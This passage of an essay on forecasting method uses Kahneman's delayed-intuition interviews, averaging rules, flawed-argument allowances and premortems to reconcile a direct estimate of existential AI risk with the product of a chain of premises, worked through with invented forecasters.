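Kahneman later redesigned the army's interviews for combat recruits, as he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. He had them instead ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before going on to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a concession, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier, and giving an overall score from 1 to 5.

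The sum of the six scores predicted the recruits' later performance much better than the old impressions had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes score predicted it about as well as the sum did, and the final formula gave that score as much weight as the six traits together. Intuition, which had been nearly useless when it came first, was valuable after the six traits had been scored.

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned this into a method for business decisions called the mediating assessments protocol, which they described in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). A company considering a takeover, for example, would choose six or seven attributes in advance, discuss and score each one separately, and only then make an overall judgement with the scores in view. Kahneman told the Washington Post that one of the protocol's essential purposes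 was "to delay intuition". A later description, *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, gives its main aim as reducing noise in people's judgements.

A forecaster could do the same with AI risk by working through the premises one at a time and then giving a direct estimate. The forecaster should give this estimate before multiplying the premises' probabilities, so that the product can't influence it.

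A direct estimate made this way draws on the premises, so it will share some of their mistakes and provide a weaker check on the product. To avoid this, a forecaster can also write down a direct estimate at the beginning. If the first estimate is 20%, the later one 8% and the product 2%, thinking about the premises has lowered the forecaster's estimate, but by less than the product implies it should have.

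The army's result also depended on conditions that AI risk lacks. Interviewers had met many recruits, and the army could check both kinds of score against how the recruits later performed. Nobody has shown that a delayed hunch about AI is better than an early one, though it is plausible.

### Averaging 20% and 2%

Suppose Lena, an invented forecaster, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 20%. She then writes down five premises, each assuming the earlier ones:

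1. Companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work: 90%.
2. It is hard to keep under control: 50%.
3. Companies release it anyway and it does serious damage: 50%.
4. People fail to contain it: 30%.
5. The damage is permanent and existential: 30%.

The product is about 2%. The quickest way to combine the two figures is to average them, and there is evidence that this can help even when both come from the same person. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people for the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think about why, and answer again. Averaging the two answers reduced the error by about 4% for this group, but made almost no difference for people who had simply answered twice. A second estimate is most useful when the person reaches it by a different method, and estimating directly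 is quite different from working through a chain of premises.

The plain average of 20% and 2% is 11%. Averaging the log-odds, as Froolow in effect did with the simulated products, gives about 6.7%. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The square root of 4 × 49 is 14, so the combined odds are 1 to 14.

The plain average has a guarantee attached. Its Brier score will be better than the average of the two separate scores whatever happens:

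| | Average score of 20% and 2% | Score of 11% | Score of 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.800 | 0.792 | 0.871 |
| No catastrophe | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Lower scores are better. The log-odds average scores even better if there is no catastrophe, but if there is one, it scores worse than the average of the two separate scores.

The right choice depends on what the numbers represent, as in the dispute over Froolow's 1.6%. If she believes that one method worked and the other failed, but has no idea which, her probability should be 11%. If she thinks both are noisy estimates from the same evidence, with errors that tend to multiply or divide the odds, 6.7% is more reasonable.

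Errors also affect the two averages differently. If Lena misplaces a decimal point twice and her product comes out as 0.02%, the plain average falls only from 11% to 10%, while the log-odds average falls from 6.7% to 0.7%. The plain average is barely affected by a chain that is far too low, but a direct estimate that is far too high can still distort it. Raising the 20% to 80% would raise the plain average to 41%.

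### Allowing for a flawed argument

Lena could instead estimate how likely it is that her premise chain is any good. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) proposed this for arguments about very unlikely disasters in *Probing the Improbable*. One of their cases was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If a physicist's argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is much greater than one in a billion, and most of the remaining risk may lie there. They write the probability of a disaster X, given an argument A, as

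P(X) = P(A sound) × P(X if A is sound) + P(A flawed) × P(X if A is flawed).

Suppose Lena thinks there is a 30% chance that her chain has a serious flaw, such as poor conditioning or a missing route, and that she would then fall back on her direct estimate of 20%. Her combined estimate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. Taking the plain average of the two estimates, which is 11%, amounts to assuming a 50% chance of a serious flaw.

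The allowance matters most when a product is tiny. David Thorstad's premises multiplied to about 1 in 5 million, a number he has since called "too generous". In his essay, Carlsmith points out that a person with this estimate can expect at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. Someone who gave Thorstad's reasoning a 10% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 1% in that case, should answer about 0.1%, 5,000 times as high. High estimates need an allowance too, but it changes them by a smaller factor. A 10% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 20% would lower a product of 77% to 71%.

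The fallback number is difficult to choose. Lena used her direct estimate, but that could be flawed too. Doubts about the arithmetic don't by themselves justify returning to a direct estimate that she formed after reading frightening stories.

### Tracing the gap

Taking either average assumes that nothing more could be known about Lena's figures. She can do better by investigating why they differ by a factor of ten.

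A useful first step is to make a direct estimate partway along the chain of premises. The probabilities of her first three premises multiply to 22.5%, which she finds reasonable, and those of her last two multiply to 9%. She then imagines that AI that is hard to control is already loose and has done serious damage, and directly estimates a 40% chance of existential catastrophe. This same check led Carlsmith to drop his 5% estimate.

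So the disagreement is in premises 4 and 5. Looking at premise 5 again, Lena realises she had been thinking of wars and epidemics, from which people recovered. But under premise 4, people have already failed to contain the AI, which would still be there to prevent a recovery. She raises her probability for premise 5 to 80% and for premise 4 to 50%. The product becomes 9%.

That still leaves 11 points of her original 20% to explain. They can't all come from this chain, because catastrophe would then have to follow 89% of the time when its first three premises hold, which she doesn't believe. When she asks herself what else she had in mind, she remembers worrying that a small group might use obedient AI to take power permanently, which her premises don't cover. She gives this a 5% chance in the futures where the chain fails, which adds about 4.6 points and brings the total to nearly 14%.

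She can't account for the last six points. They might reflect evidence she can't state, or the lingering effect of a vivid podcast. She could examine them the way the researchers did with the nurses, by recalling particular incidents that had worried her and asking what each one was evidence of. If she finds nothing, she might settle on 14% or 15%, which is higher than either average.

Suppose another forecaster, Omar, starts with the same premises and the same two figures. When he examines his 20%, he finds that it was for AI "going badly", which included disasters that people would recover from and catastrophes after 2070. His direct estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 4%. He also keeps his probabilities for premises 4 and 5, because he expects many other AI systems to help contain a dangerous one, and he finds omitted routes that add about one percentage point. Omar ends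 up at 3% or 4%, which is lower than either average.

Averaging would have given Lena and Omar the same answer, even though their reasons supported opposite conclusions. It is still a sensible fallback for any part of the gap between two estimates that a person can't explain.

Tracing can bias an estimate, because people can stop as soon as they like the answer. If Lena looks for missing routes only when a product feels too low, tracing will only raise her estimates. Klein's *premortem*, which Kahneman and Klein both recommend, can help. In a business, a team imagines that its plan has been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Lena could do this twice, first imagining that AI has caused a catastrophe by 2070 and explaining why her 2% was so wrong, then imagining a safe and ordinary 2070 and explaining what had misled her into saying 20%.
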